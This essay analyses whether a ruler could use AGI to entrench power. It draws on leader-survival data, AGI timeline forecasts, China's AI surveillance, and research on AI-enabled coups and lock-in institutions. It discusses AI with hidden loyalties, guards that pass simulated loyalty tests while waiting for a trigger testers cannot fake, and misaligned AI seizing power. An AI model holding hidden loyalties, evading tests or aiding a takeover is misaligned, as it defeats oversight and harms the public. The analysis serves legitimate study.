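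Results like this can change a good deal with the method. In the earlier draft, Zhu (2024), *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, overstayers looked much safer than coup leaders. They lasted an average of 10.8 years beyond the end of their lawful term, while coup leaders lasted 5.4 years and faced 2.4 times the risk of forced removal at any given time. The 2025 thesis, which used a stricter list of autocoups and accounted for regime type, overturned that conclusion. Among leaders who lasted at least 180 days, overstayers faced 1.22 times the risk of those who had entered office normally, and coup leaders faced 1.26 times the risk. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

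The type of regime mattered more. Compared with leaders of dominant-party regimes, leaders of military regimes faced about three times the risk, and leaders of personalist regimes, where one man holds power rather than a party or the army, faced 1.78 times the risk. A president who weakens his own party so that nobody in it can challenge him may therefore be increasing his own risk.

The thesis does not show that overstaying is pointless, though. Only 20 of its 58 overstayers lost power by force, and with so few cases the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.0. Zhu also counted only forced removals, so a leader who lost an election, finished his term or died in office left the sample at that point. Most leaders who enter office normally also leave it normally. According to the 2024 draft, 213 of 1,472 such leaders between 1945 and 2015 had an irregular exit, compared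 with 158 of the 308 who had entered irregularly. An overstayer may be no safer from a coup than other leaders, but he has avoided the normal exit by which most of them lose office.

How a leader took power may still affect how long he keeps it. Sudduth and Bell (2018), in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, found that dictators who overthrow an entire regime with a strong and loyal coalition are much less likely to be ousted, because they have shown potential rivals how strong they are. The emergency president has only shown that he can win a vote in the legislature. He and his generals may not know whether the army would fire on protesters for him.

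Sometimes another group removes a ruler who overstays. In Niger, President Mamadou Tandja extended his term unconstitutionally, and the army removed him in February 2010. The officers promised to restore constitutional government and held elections the next year. A ruler with an automated army would not face that risk, so people who wanted him gone would lose an unpleasant last resort.

### Why long-serving rulers look safe

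On average, rulers' risk of losing power falls the longer they stay, as we would expect if they use their time in office to secure more of it. In *Time and Power in Africa* (1989), Bienen and van de Walle studied African leaders using the kind of life tables that actuaries use for mortality. They found that the risk of losing power fell with time in office and depended little on the country or leader. Their 1991 book, *Of Time and Power*, reported a falling risk among 2,256 leaders in 167 countries.

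The pattern may not hold for every kind of government. In *Transfers of Governmental Power*, Alt and King (1994) discuss a dispute over whether a parliamentary cabinet's risk of falling changes during its life. They and two colleagues had modelled the risk as constant, and their critics argued that it rises.

But a falling average risk doesn't show that any ruler became more secure. As in the earlier example of fragile and solid regimes, the average falls even when each regime's risk stays the same, because the fragile ones collapse first.

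The finding that particular countries and leaders make little difference does not rule this out, because the important difference might be something nobody recorded, such as whether the presidential guard likes the president. Checking how far the average risk falls does not help much either. If a few regimes start with almost no risk, the average could approach zero as the others lose power, without anyone's position improving.

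Comparing rulers who took a particular step with similar rulers who didn't is more informative. Maboudi and colleagues tried to do this with term limits, and their result is better evidence for entrenchment than the falling curve, even though strong presidents may be more likely to take the step. The German sequence is also good evidence, although it is only one case. Hitler was plainly harder to remove in August 1934 than in February 1933, and the reasons are documented.

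Dictators may also have become better at staying in power. Jacob Nyrup of the University of Oslo reports that their average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average age of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. In *The Case Against Eternal Life*, a conference paper, he considers three explanations: dictators live longer, they have found better ways to avoid removal, or they are older when they take power. The first two fit better. If he is right about strategy, dictators have learned from one another's mistakes. This partly answers the objection that a ruler can't learn from the coup that removes him, because later rulers can learn from it. But that learning took many dictators seventy years, and the emergency president might have much less time.

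### If dictators stopped ageing

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told 80,000 Hours in May 2018 that he had used databases of political leaders to model how age affects an authoritarian ruler's chance of losing power. When he removed the effect of ageing from the model, the average time in power rose from about twelve years to about sixteen.

The effect is small because few dictators become too old to hold on to power. Most lose it to the people around them, who have power of their own and may get tired of waiting. Sandberg also found that a dictator's risk of losing power is high at first, when he has many enemies, and drops as he gets rid of his competitors. It then stays fairly low for a while before slowly rising again, partly because he is getting older. The early drop fits the escape-velocity argument, but the later rise fits only to the extent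 that ageing causes it.

Caplan had said on the same podcast that if Stalin had not aged, there was an 80% chance he would still be ruling Russia. Caplan and Sandberg could both be right, because Stalin, who ruled until he died, was not an average dictator.

The exceptional ruler is also the one who matters for lock-in. Suppose that 2% of dictators would rule for a thousand years if they never aged. They would add about twenty years to the average, five times the effect that Sandberg found. His model would probably miss them, because every ruler in the databases did age and the data can't show how long the most secure would have ruled otherwise. Sandberg's estimate is a good reason to think that most dictators would still lose power even with life extension, but it provides little reassurance about one who no longer faces any threat from the people around him.

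These averages also give a rough idea of how many real rulers would last until AGI arrives. The calculations in the table are original to this report. They assume that a ruler faces the same risk of losing power every year, which is not true. The first two rows use the averages from Zhu's 2024 draft.

| Type of ruler | Average years in power | Yearly risk this implies | Chance of lasting 5 years | Chance of lasting 20 years |
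|---|---|---|---|---|
| Came in through a coup | 5.4 | 19% | 36% | 2% |
| Overstayed, counted from the end of the lawful term | 10.8 | 9% | 62% | 14% |
| Sandberg's average authoritarian ruler | 12 | 8% | 65% | 18% |
| The same ruler without ageing | 16 | 6% | 72% | 28% |

Most rulers of every type will be gone before AGI arrives if it is twenty years away, but if it is five years away, most rulers other than coup leaders will still be in power. The risk of losing power is highest at the start, so over five years a new ruler would probably do worse than the table suggests, and one who had already survived his first few years would probably do better. Whoever is in power when AGI arrives may well have taken over recently, although an established ruler is individually more likely than a new one to last until then.

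### Four causes of past collapse

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman identify four categories of reasons why past governments fell. They accept that the categories overlap and that the list may be incomplete. They use it to argue that past instability is weak evidence about a future with AGI, because AGI could remove the causes.

Foreign intervention ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years, and the Spanish and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire after about a century. Foreigners can also change a country without conquering it. Japan had almost given up guns during its long isolation, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no foreigners to fear, and Finnveden and colleagues argue that we can't conclude much from the lack of one so far, since it has not been technologically feasible for very long. The emergency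 president would still have foreigners to fear. Hitler was very secure at home in 1939, but he fell after attacking countries that were together stronger than Germany.

The second cause is ageing and death. Caplan thought that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Sandberg's four-year estimate doesn't make this cause unimportant, because it is an estimate of how long one person keeps power rather than how long a system keeps its aims. A ruling party can outlive its founder by decades and still abandon much of what he wanted. Democracies change in a similar way as younger voters replace older ones. If medicine ended ageing, or if AI systems that don't die held the important posts, this cause could disappear.

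New technologies and ways of organising society can also favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made them more willing to accept it. The printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Finnveden and colleagues think that such changes would stop mattering once every major technology had been invented, and possibly much sooner. A new idea can bring down a regime only if the people who adopt it have a realistic chance of winning. They would have almost no chance against a regime that could make any number of loyal AI systems. This argument applies only to a regime that is already dominant. A president who is still waiting for AGI to secure his power has no such advantage, and AGI could help his opponents first.

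Internal rebellion is the last of the four, and Finnveden and colleagues divide it according to what the regime's own supporters do. In some cases the army or security forces carry out a coup or let one happen, and in others a rebellion succeeds even though they fight it. Betrayal by supporters has been a very common danger. In the data Zhu used for the 2024 draft, coups account for 246 of the 374 cases in which a leader lost power irregularly. If AI systems that shared the regime's goals did the work of soldiers and police, the regime would no longer depend on human supporters who could turn against it. If it were also powerful enough relative to the rebels, the other kind of rebellion would be hopeless too.

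AGI would change a ruler's prospects most by removing the danger that has ended so many dictatorships. It would have made no difference to Sulla, who had a loyal army, a frightened Senate and no time limit, and chose to resign.

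## Holding power at home until AGI arrives, and ruling through AI afterwards

Unlike Sulla, the emergency president wants to stay, and AGI can only secure his rule if he is still in office when it arrives. Suppose he faces a constant risk of losing power and, like the average authoritarian ruler in Sandberg's estimate, can expect to last twelve years. He then has an 85% chance of lasting two more years, a 72% chance of lasting four and a 14% chance of lasting twenty-four. (The formula, e^(−t/12), spreads the risk evenly through each year, so it gives slightly higher chances than the yearly calculation used earlier.) Current forecasts of when AGI will arrive cover the whole range from two to twenty-four years.

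### When forecasters expect AGI

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is defined as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's dates only slightly closer and acknowledged that its original method had "huge weaknesses". The method extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knows what length would amount to an automated coder, or whether any length would.

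In November the group moved its dates much further. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in the research. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company would rather keep such a system and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

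METR's estimate is a weak basis for such a large change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it might overstate the real improvement. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had put the chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029 at only 50%, so the forecast has changed a lot in three months and could change back.

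The expected wait is much longer in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute asked a panel of experts when most of them would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave a median of 2047.

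The panel may be underestimating the pace of AI progress. It was surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026, half a year before METR's report. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. Experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The experts' error is a reason to give the earlier dates some weight, though being wrong about eighteen months doesn't prove that they are wrong about 2050.

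These forecasts also concern different things. An automated coder only has to write software. The panel's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Neither has to do physical work such as driving a police van or guarding a palace gate. Full AGI, which also covers physical work, would probably come later.

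The last column of this table is an original calculation for the average ruler, counting from late 2026.

| Wait | What might have arrived by then | Chance he is still in power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | A superhuman AI researcher, as Lifland and colleagues now expect | 92% |
| 2 years | An automated coder, on the April forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues | 85% |
| 4 years | More general AI, if it takes two years longer than the coder | 72% |
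| 13 years | AGI, on the early quarter of dates from the Forecasting Research Institute panel | 34% |
| 24 years | AGI, on the panel's median date | 14% |
| 39 years | AGI, on all but the latest quarter of the panel's dates | 4% |

Someone who accepts the panel's forecast should put the president's chance of still being in power when AGI arrives above 14%, because the panel is unsure about the date and an early arrival would raise his chance more than a late one would lower it. As a rough calculation, if AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2034, 2044, 2057 or 2080, which fits the panel's answers fairly well, his average chance is about 20%.

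On the earliest forecasts, the dictator barely needs to entrench himself. If AI can do all white-collar work before 2028, his three lawful years are long enough, and so is an ordinary four-year term. The outcome then depends on who is in office next year and what the law lets them do with the technology. If AGI arrives in 2050, he has to extend three years of emergency powers to twenty-four, which most rulers would fail to do.

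### Whether escape velocity is possible today

MacAskill's claim that someone could already reach lock-in escape velocity depends on these dates, because somebody now in power would have to hold on until AGI arrives. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a shorter version of the argument on the forum LessWrong, he gave a more than one in three chance that an intelligence explosion would start within ten years.

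He claims only that this is possible, so one suitable ruler would be enough to make him right. But whether a particular ruler has reached escape velocity depends on when AGI arrives, which the ruler doesn't know and mostly can't control. A president with a moderately loyal army may already have reached it if AGI comes in 2028, but probably hasn't if AGI comes in 2050.

A dictator who held power until AGI arrived would also need access to the technology. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill lists Russia, China, India, Hungary, Turkey and Belarus as recent cases of leaders entrenching and extending their power. Lukashenko had ruled Belarus for thirty-one years when the essay was published, longer than the wait until 2050. But Belarus doesn't build advanced AI, so he would need a foreign supplier, who could ask for something in return or keep a way to switch the systems off. MacAskill's claim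 is plausible, but it applies to very few people. China comes closest to meeting both conditions, because it abolished its president's two-term limit in 2018 and its companies build some of the world's best AI.

### What AI already does for rulers

A ruler waiting for AGI can use weaker AI to lower his risk of losing power. It can pick faces out of a crowd, remove social media posts as people write them, and estimate who is likely to join a protest so that the police can visit them first.

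The most careful measurements come from China in the 2010s, when AI was far weaker than it is now. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined whether Chinese police bought facial-recognition AI in response to unrest, and whether it worked. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*, the study covered 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million government contracts.

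When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, the local police's purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A change in the local economy, for example, might have caused both, so Beraja and colleagues also looked at unrest that they could predict from the weather and from protests elsewhere in the country. A thunderstorm is unlikely to affect police budgets except by affecting unrest. The effect was larger for this unrest, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

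It was harder to find out whether the AI worked. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. The researchers instead compared how much unrest different prefectures had in weather that usually makes it more likely. Prefectures where the police had already bought more AI had less unrest in such weather. AI that other government departments had bought made no such difference, which suggests that police use of the technology was responsible.

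The government's purchases also helped companies improve the technology. Two years after a company won its first police contract in a restive area, it was producing about 49% more software than it otherwise would have, including products for ordinary businesses. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting. This is close to the pattern the escape-velocity argument depends on, in which a regime uses its present security to gain more security later. But Beraja and colleagues measured local unrest, not whether the Communist Party stays in power, and they say explicitly that they don't think China's stability comes mainly from AI.

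Democracies use similar systems. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* describes a study of six systems for mass surveillance, predictive policing and the manipulation of information, some from democratic countries. One is a network of number-plate cameras that Flock, a private American company, sells to neighbourhoods and businesses. A president who takes emergency powers in such a country could demand the records of the existing surveillance system instead of building a new one.

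Courts can still interfere with police use of facial recognition, at least for a while. During India's mass youth protests over leaked exam papers in 2026, police drove vans with 360-degree cameras into the demonstrations and checked faces against their databases. The Human Rights Foundation reports that activists have challenged the practice in court, including in a case before the Delhi High Court. The president would need to defeat cases like these, or replace the judges, before he could rely on the cameras.

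### Why surveillance has limits

In November 2022, crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other Chinese cities protested against the government's Covid lockdowns. China had spent a decade building what was probably the world's most advanced surveillance system, but it didn't prevent the protests. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words to censor. The police later traced some of them. The protests led the government to drop most of the restrictions in December, though the party stayed in power.

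More recent research on Chinese cities, which used street-view photographs to locate cameras, suggests that cameras alone have no reliable effect on the number of protests across a city. Cities with more facial recognition have fewer protests, particularly where cameras are also dense. This fits the findings of Beraja and colleagues, but it is only a correlation. It also implies that a ruler has to pay for both cameras and software.

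People also adapt. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* (2026), a paper from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), describes how governments identify protesters after a protest to make being seen there personally riskier, and how protesters respond by shielding themselves. The president might then face fewer marches but more secret organisations, which would not necessarily make him safer.

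Censorship can provoke the unrest it is supposed to prevent. In September 2025 Nepal's government ordered a block on 26 social media platforms, including Facebook and YouTube. Young people who were already angry about corruption protested, the police shot some of them dead, and the prime minister resigned five days after the order. Nepal was a democracy and the block didn't involve AI, but AI censorship carries some of the same risk if people notice it. It can also leave a ruler badly informed, because it deletes complaints that were one of his few reliable sources of information about public opinion.

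*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a comment from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that AI's effects depend on existing institutions, the strength of civil society and how a government adopts the technology. That seems right for today's AI. Surveillance of public spaces also does little to stop generals from staging a coup, and coups removed about two-thirds of the leaders who lost power irregularly in the data Zhu used.

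Suppose, for a rough estimate, that coups also make up two-thirds of the average ruler's risk and that surveillance removes the rest. His expected time in power would rise from twelve years to about eighteen, and his chance of lasting until 2050 would rise from 14% to 26%. That is a large improvement, but his rule would still be far from secure. To do much better, he must also protect himself from the armed men around him. Today's AI can help by reading officers' messages, but people still have to read the reports and make the arrests.

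### The people who could refuse

Rulers have always depended on people who could refuse to cooperate. In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Senior civil servants wouldn't take his orders, the central bank wouldn't give him money, and workers went on a general strike that shut down the city. Kapp gave up after four days, although his soldiers still held the streets.

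Soldiers can refuse too. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that he had not passed on an order from Yoon to have lawmakers dragged out of the building. The lawmakers voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

AGI could do the work of all these people. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. If Yoon's soldiers had been machines that obeyed him, he wouldn't have needed the commander's cooperation. If machines had run Berlin's ministries, banks and power stations, a general strike would have achieved very little.

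A ruler probably won't be able to replace everyone with AI at once. The forecasts for the next few years concern office work, so the president might have software that obeys him writing his regulations and analysing his surveillance data while his soldiers are still human. That would protect him from a strike by civil servants before it protected him from a coup, because the army, the group most likely to remove him, would be the last he could replace.

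But robots may not lag for long. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. They also point out that a few battalions have been enough for successful coups when they could keep other forces from intervening. A ruler might likewise be able to deter a coup with a modest number of loyal machines around the palace, the broadcasters and the main barracks, long before he could replace the whole army.

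### Three ways AI could help a ruler in office

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three things that would make it easier for a small group to seize power with advanced AI: AI staff loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to very powerful systems. They were writing mainly about coups, but all three would also affect a ruler already in office.

**AI staff loyal to one leader.** An ordinary plotter would have to get control of an army's machines, but the president is already commander-in-chief and can ask for machines that obey him without arousing suspicion. He may have innocent reasons, since every leader would like staff who do what he asks. Davidson and colleagues imagine a country that rushes to deploy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which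 comes first when the two conflict.

This gap could decide whether the president leaves. Suppose his three years run out and he announces that the emergency continues. The legislature meets and declares that his powers have ended, and he orders the robots to clear the chamber. Both claim the law is on their side, so an instruction to obey the law doesn't settle what the robots should do. A human officer could stall, call a judge or look at what other officers are doing. Developers could train robots to refuse in such cases, but Davidson and colleagues expect people to be reluctant to let military machines second-guess orders. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law.

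The president's emergency makes this easier. Davidson and colleagues warn that heads of state might use emergency powers to deploy AI quickly, with little oversight from the other branches of government. He could also plausibly cite the cyberattack that gave him his powers as a reason to put new AI systems into the ministries and the army. Once he had enough of these systems, he could replace his human allies and would no longer have to share power or money to keep them loyal.

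An AI system with a **hidden loyalty** appears to serve its official owner but secretly serves someone else. Davidson and colleagues consider the leaders of AI companies the people most likely to arrange this. AI systems that secretly favoured a ruler could make him much harder to remove, because legislators and judges would see no reason to object to systems that looked neutral.

But hidden loyalties could hurt the president as much as help him. The people who build his AI could make it secretly loyal to themselves, and the more of his guard he automates, the more he depends on their honesty. Roman emperors had a similar problem with their bodyguards, the Praetorian Guard, who killed several of them. The president might not be able to check the AI's loyalty independently. Davidson and colleagues think that a developer with a large technical lead might be the only organisation able to inspect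 its own systems properly. He could buy from several competing companies or take control of the leading developer. Either would take time, and the second would give the developer's staff an obvious reason to resist him.

**Exclusive access.** If only a few people can use the best AI, they gain an advantage even before any army uses it. Davidson and colleagues think such systems could plan political strategy, write propaganda, find weaknesses in constitutional safeguards and break into computer networks. They expect access to narrow because rising costs could leave fewer companies at the frontier, a government might merge the leading projects for security, and companies are likely to keep their most dangerous systems from the public.

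Companies already restrict access to some AI systems. Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for general release and initially limited it to its own staff, a few customers and partners who used it to find and fix security flaws. The restriction was sensible, but it left a private company deciding who could use a tool of national importance. A president with emergency powers could make that decision himself and justify it on national security grounds.

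The president could use this exclusive access before any of the other changes happen. He might use it to learn which judges to replace first, how to word a decree so that a court upholds it, or which general is likely to turn on him. This advice would have helped Yoon, whose attempt was badly prepared, more than it would have helped Augustus. Exclusive access also makes the first danger worse, because the president could ask for help getting loyal machines into the army.

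### What could stop him

Armies may adopt AI too slowly for the president to benefit. They buy equipment over many years, and officers have reasons to distrust AI soldiers that can't disobey. If AI that could replace soldiers arrived in 2028 but the army took another ten years to deploy it, the president would have to wait about twelve years in total, and an average ruler would have a 37% chance of lasting that long.

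Davidson and colleagues reply that military competition will push armies to automate quickly. They expect millions of AI researchers to develop weapons so fast that a cautious army would fear falling behind its rivals, and they think leaders could easily dismiss warnings about coups as speculative. This reply is strongest for great powers, which have rivals to fear. In most other countries, the army's main job may be to keep the government in place, and its generals could see that the robots were meant to replace them. They would have good reason to move against the dictator before the robots were ready. The years just before automation might therefore be especially dangerous for him, unless he can build the robots in secret or persuade the generals that they will keep their positions.

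A dictator may also be unable to trust his AI to stay within its orders, a problem he would not have with loyal human guards. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that several autonomous AI agents were involved in hacking incidents in 2026. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that in October OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models on the live internet because of "significant risks". Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

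A ruler doesn't need perfect machines, because human guards are unreliable too. An AI guard with a 3% chance of failing him each year would be an improvement on an officer corps with a 5% chance of overthrowing him. But thousands of copies of one system may share the same flaw. When one regiment mutinies, the ruler can send another, but a fault or a successful hack could disable every machine on the same day. Davidson and colleagues think that if the AI is secretly misaligned, a coup might succeed for a time, until the AI took power for itself. Unreliable AI therefore makes permanent human rule less likely, but it doesn't make the attempt any safer for everyone else.

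Other people might soon have AI nearly as good as the president's. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights, the files that let others run and modify the model, by 4 November. According to AI Forecast Ledger, it scored above the leading models from OpenAI and Google and below only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. If such models stay this close to the best ones, exiles, rival politicians and foreign governments could use them for political and technical advice.

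That comparison covers only models that companies have announced. The Indian Express reports that METR found Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. The blogger Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration becomes obvious only if one counts such internal models. If progress has doubled in speed, a six-month delay before release creates as large a lead as a year's delay used to. A ruler with access to the internal models might therefore be further ahead than the public rankings suggest.

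Besides a good model, opponents would need computing power to run many copies of it, and a ruler can seize data centres at home or cut off their electricity. They would also have no access to police databases and no factories to build drones. Open models would probably help a group of students less than they would help foreign governments or a faction of the army, which are still the opponents a dictator should worry about most.

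The people who build and operate these systems could refuse to help a president while he still needs them, and for now he would need many of them. METR found that Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant and remain in control of the work. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had concluded AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". If a few hundred key researchers refused to build a president's private army, he would have trouble replacing them.

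AI company staff would lose most of their leverage when the superhuman researcher arrives, which Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027. By definition, a company with one would no longer want its human researchers. Staff who intend to refuse would therefore have to do so earlier, when the danger may still look remote and each request seems harmless. An engineer who trains a system to follow lawful instructions hasn't obviously done anything wrong, and neither has a police chief who hires fewer officers because cameras do part of their work. Beraja and colleagues found that after Chinese police agencies bought more facial-recognition AI, they hired fewer officers and shifted the remaining jobs towards desk work.

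How people refuse also matters. Davidson and colleagues describe a popular president who puts loyal AI throughout the government despite press outrage and a wave of resignations. The resignations do him little harm because he was planning to replace those officials anyway. Kapp failed because officials stayed in their posts and did nothing for him. Officials could still use that tactic against the emergency president, but only until he has machines to do their jobs.

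## How AGI-run institutions could outlast their founders

Once machines can do the work of officials and soldiers, the emergency president no longer has to worry that people will refuse his orders. But he will still die, and his successor may govern differently. He could leave the country to the machines, which don't age, with instructions to continue his policies. But no set of instructions covers every case, and the machines' goals might change as they keep learning about a changing world. Most of *AGI and Lock-In* is about how an institution could overcome these problems.

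### Storing a goal as a mind

People have long tried to bind the future with wills, scriptures and constitutions. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible, which still has enormous influence. But its authors didn't write down enough of their views for anyone to find out what they would have thought about a technology they had never heard of.

A founder with AGI could leave behind a mind that answers such questions. It might be his own, if whole-brain emulation (scanning a brain in enough detail to run it on a computer) becomes possible. Finnveden and colleagues think this will plausibly happen soon after AGI, but their argument doesn't depend on it. A newly designed AGI could spend a long time learning what the founder wants, ask him about difficult cases and store extensive data about him, to predict later what he would have said. The goal could be almost anything, from keeping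 political decisions democratic to ensuring that people revere a particular religion.

Suppose the president bans political parties that take foreign money. Forty years after his death, a new party takes money from a company that AI systems run and no human owns. The ban doesn't cover this case. Human judges would have to guess what he meant, and each generation would guess a little differently. The stored mind could rule on the case, and the police machines would enforce the ruling.

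Nobody ever asked the president about such a company, so he might have hated that ruling. This matters less for the regime's survival than one might expect. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a founder could reasonably prefer an AGI that mostly shares his values to a long line of human successors who each inherit them imperfectly. The regime that lasted would then be based partly on the AGI's interpretation of the president's values.

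### Copies and majority votes

A stored mind is a very long string of digits, and accidents will change some of them over a million years. Computers can correct these errors by keeping several copies and comparing them.

Suppose one digit in the president's files records whether elections are banned, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Three machines store the digit, and each has a 1% chance per year of flipping it. If one machine shows 0 and the other two show 1, the system restores the 1. The majority is wrong only if at least two machines flip the digit in the same year. The chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

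| Copies | Chance that most copies flip in a given year | Chance that this happens within a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Almost certain |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | Almost certain |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 29% |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 0.04% |

These calculations are original, and they assume a 1% error rate, which is far worse than a normal computer's. Even at that rate, eleven copies are enough to protect one digit. A whole mind might need a trillion digits, but with twenty-seven copies the chance of losing even one digit in a million years would be only about 0.2%.

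Engineers can also protect stored data more efficiently than by plain copying. Finnveden and colleagues cite a theorem in information theory showing that, for a long enough message, adding a fixed proportion of extra data can make the chance of error arbitrarily small. Calculations need protection too, because one wrong step can spoil everything after it. The simplest solution is to run each step on several machines and pass on the most common result. The number of machines needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion roughly doubles it.

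This assumes that errors in one copy are independent of errors in the others. If the copies share a building, one earthquake can destroy them all. The institution would therefore keep copies around the world, along with whatever else it needed to rebuild, and replace any it lost. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy it.

Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving a million years. They expect machines to do much better, because asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing plants, and machines could run on nuclear power. They are less sure about cybersecurity, because a hack might do more damage in a world with very centralised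 power than in a more divided one.

### Keeping machines loyal while they learn

Error correction ensures that a machine stores its data and runs its program correctly, but not that the program will keep pursuing the same goal. Human values change with hunger, age and social pressure, and designers who understood AI well enough could leave those influences out. But the machines would still have to learn about the world, and nobody can be confident that learning wouldn't change their goals. People's values seem to be a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking that is hard to separate from everything else they know. The meaning of a goal can also shift. For example, if there were two copies of the president, a guard whose goal is to protect the president would have to decide who counts as the president.

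Finnveden and colleagues mainly propose shifting power from machines that have learned a lot to machines that have hardly changed. The institution keeps an unused original of its AI judge. When a hard case comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy, gives the copy only the information it needs, and asks for a ruling.

The choice and order of facts could still sway the judge. The institution could therefore start many copies of the judge, brief them differently, and let them discuss the case before they vote. Voting would correct for random drift. If each of eleven copies has an independent 5% chance of getting a case wrong, the majority will be wrong about once in 170,000 cases. But voting wouldn't correct a flaw that all the copies share. If one case in a hundred contains an argument that fools every copy, the majority will be wrong at least 1% of the time, however many copies vote.

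Operators can reset machines with simple jobs to a tested state very often. Suppose a machine guard has a 0.1% chance of its goals shifting with each day of learning. Without resets, about 31% of the guards will have shifted after a year. With a reset every night, about one guard in a thousand is unreliable on any given day, and the reset restores it by the next morning. Developers already do something similar on a small scale. OpenAI argued in July 2026 that developers need to be able to pause or roll back a model because no fixed set of tests can cover everything it might do.

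An AI engineer designing the next generation of guards can't forget everything each night. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that copies which know less about the work should supervise the engineer and approve every new design. These copies might not understand each decision, but they could stop a catastrophic one. The other machines could also leave questions of interpretation to a central group of judges and try to do what the judges want. It would be easier to check that a machine was trying to do this than to check that it still understood a complicated constitution correctly. Relying on central judges would also stop machines in distant provinces from developing rival interpretations.

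The institution would also test its machines, for example by putting a copy of a guard through a simulated coup to see which side it takes. A disloyal guard might realise that the coup wasn't real and behave well until a real one came. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the testers would usually be at least as capable as the guard, so they would notice the same flaws in the simulation and could fix them. But testers would struggle to simulate ten years of experience, and a guard could also wait for a signal that they can't produce, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factorise. The institution would have to supervise machines closely whenever they faced a situation that testers couldn't simulate, and use transparency tools, which read an AI's internal computations, to look for disloyal plans.

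Some arguments might corrupt every machine that processes them. To guard against this, an institution could use weak AI to recognise those arguments and keep them away from its important machines. It could go further and stop all philosophy, or all technological progress. If it stopped technological progress too early, it might never be able to leave the Earth, but the ageing sun would not make that a problem for about a billion years.

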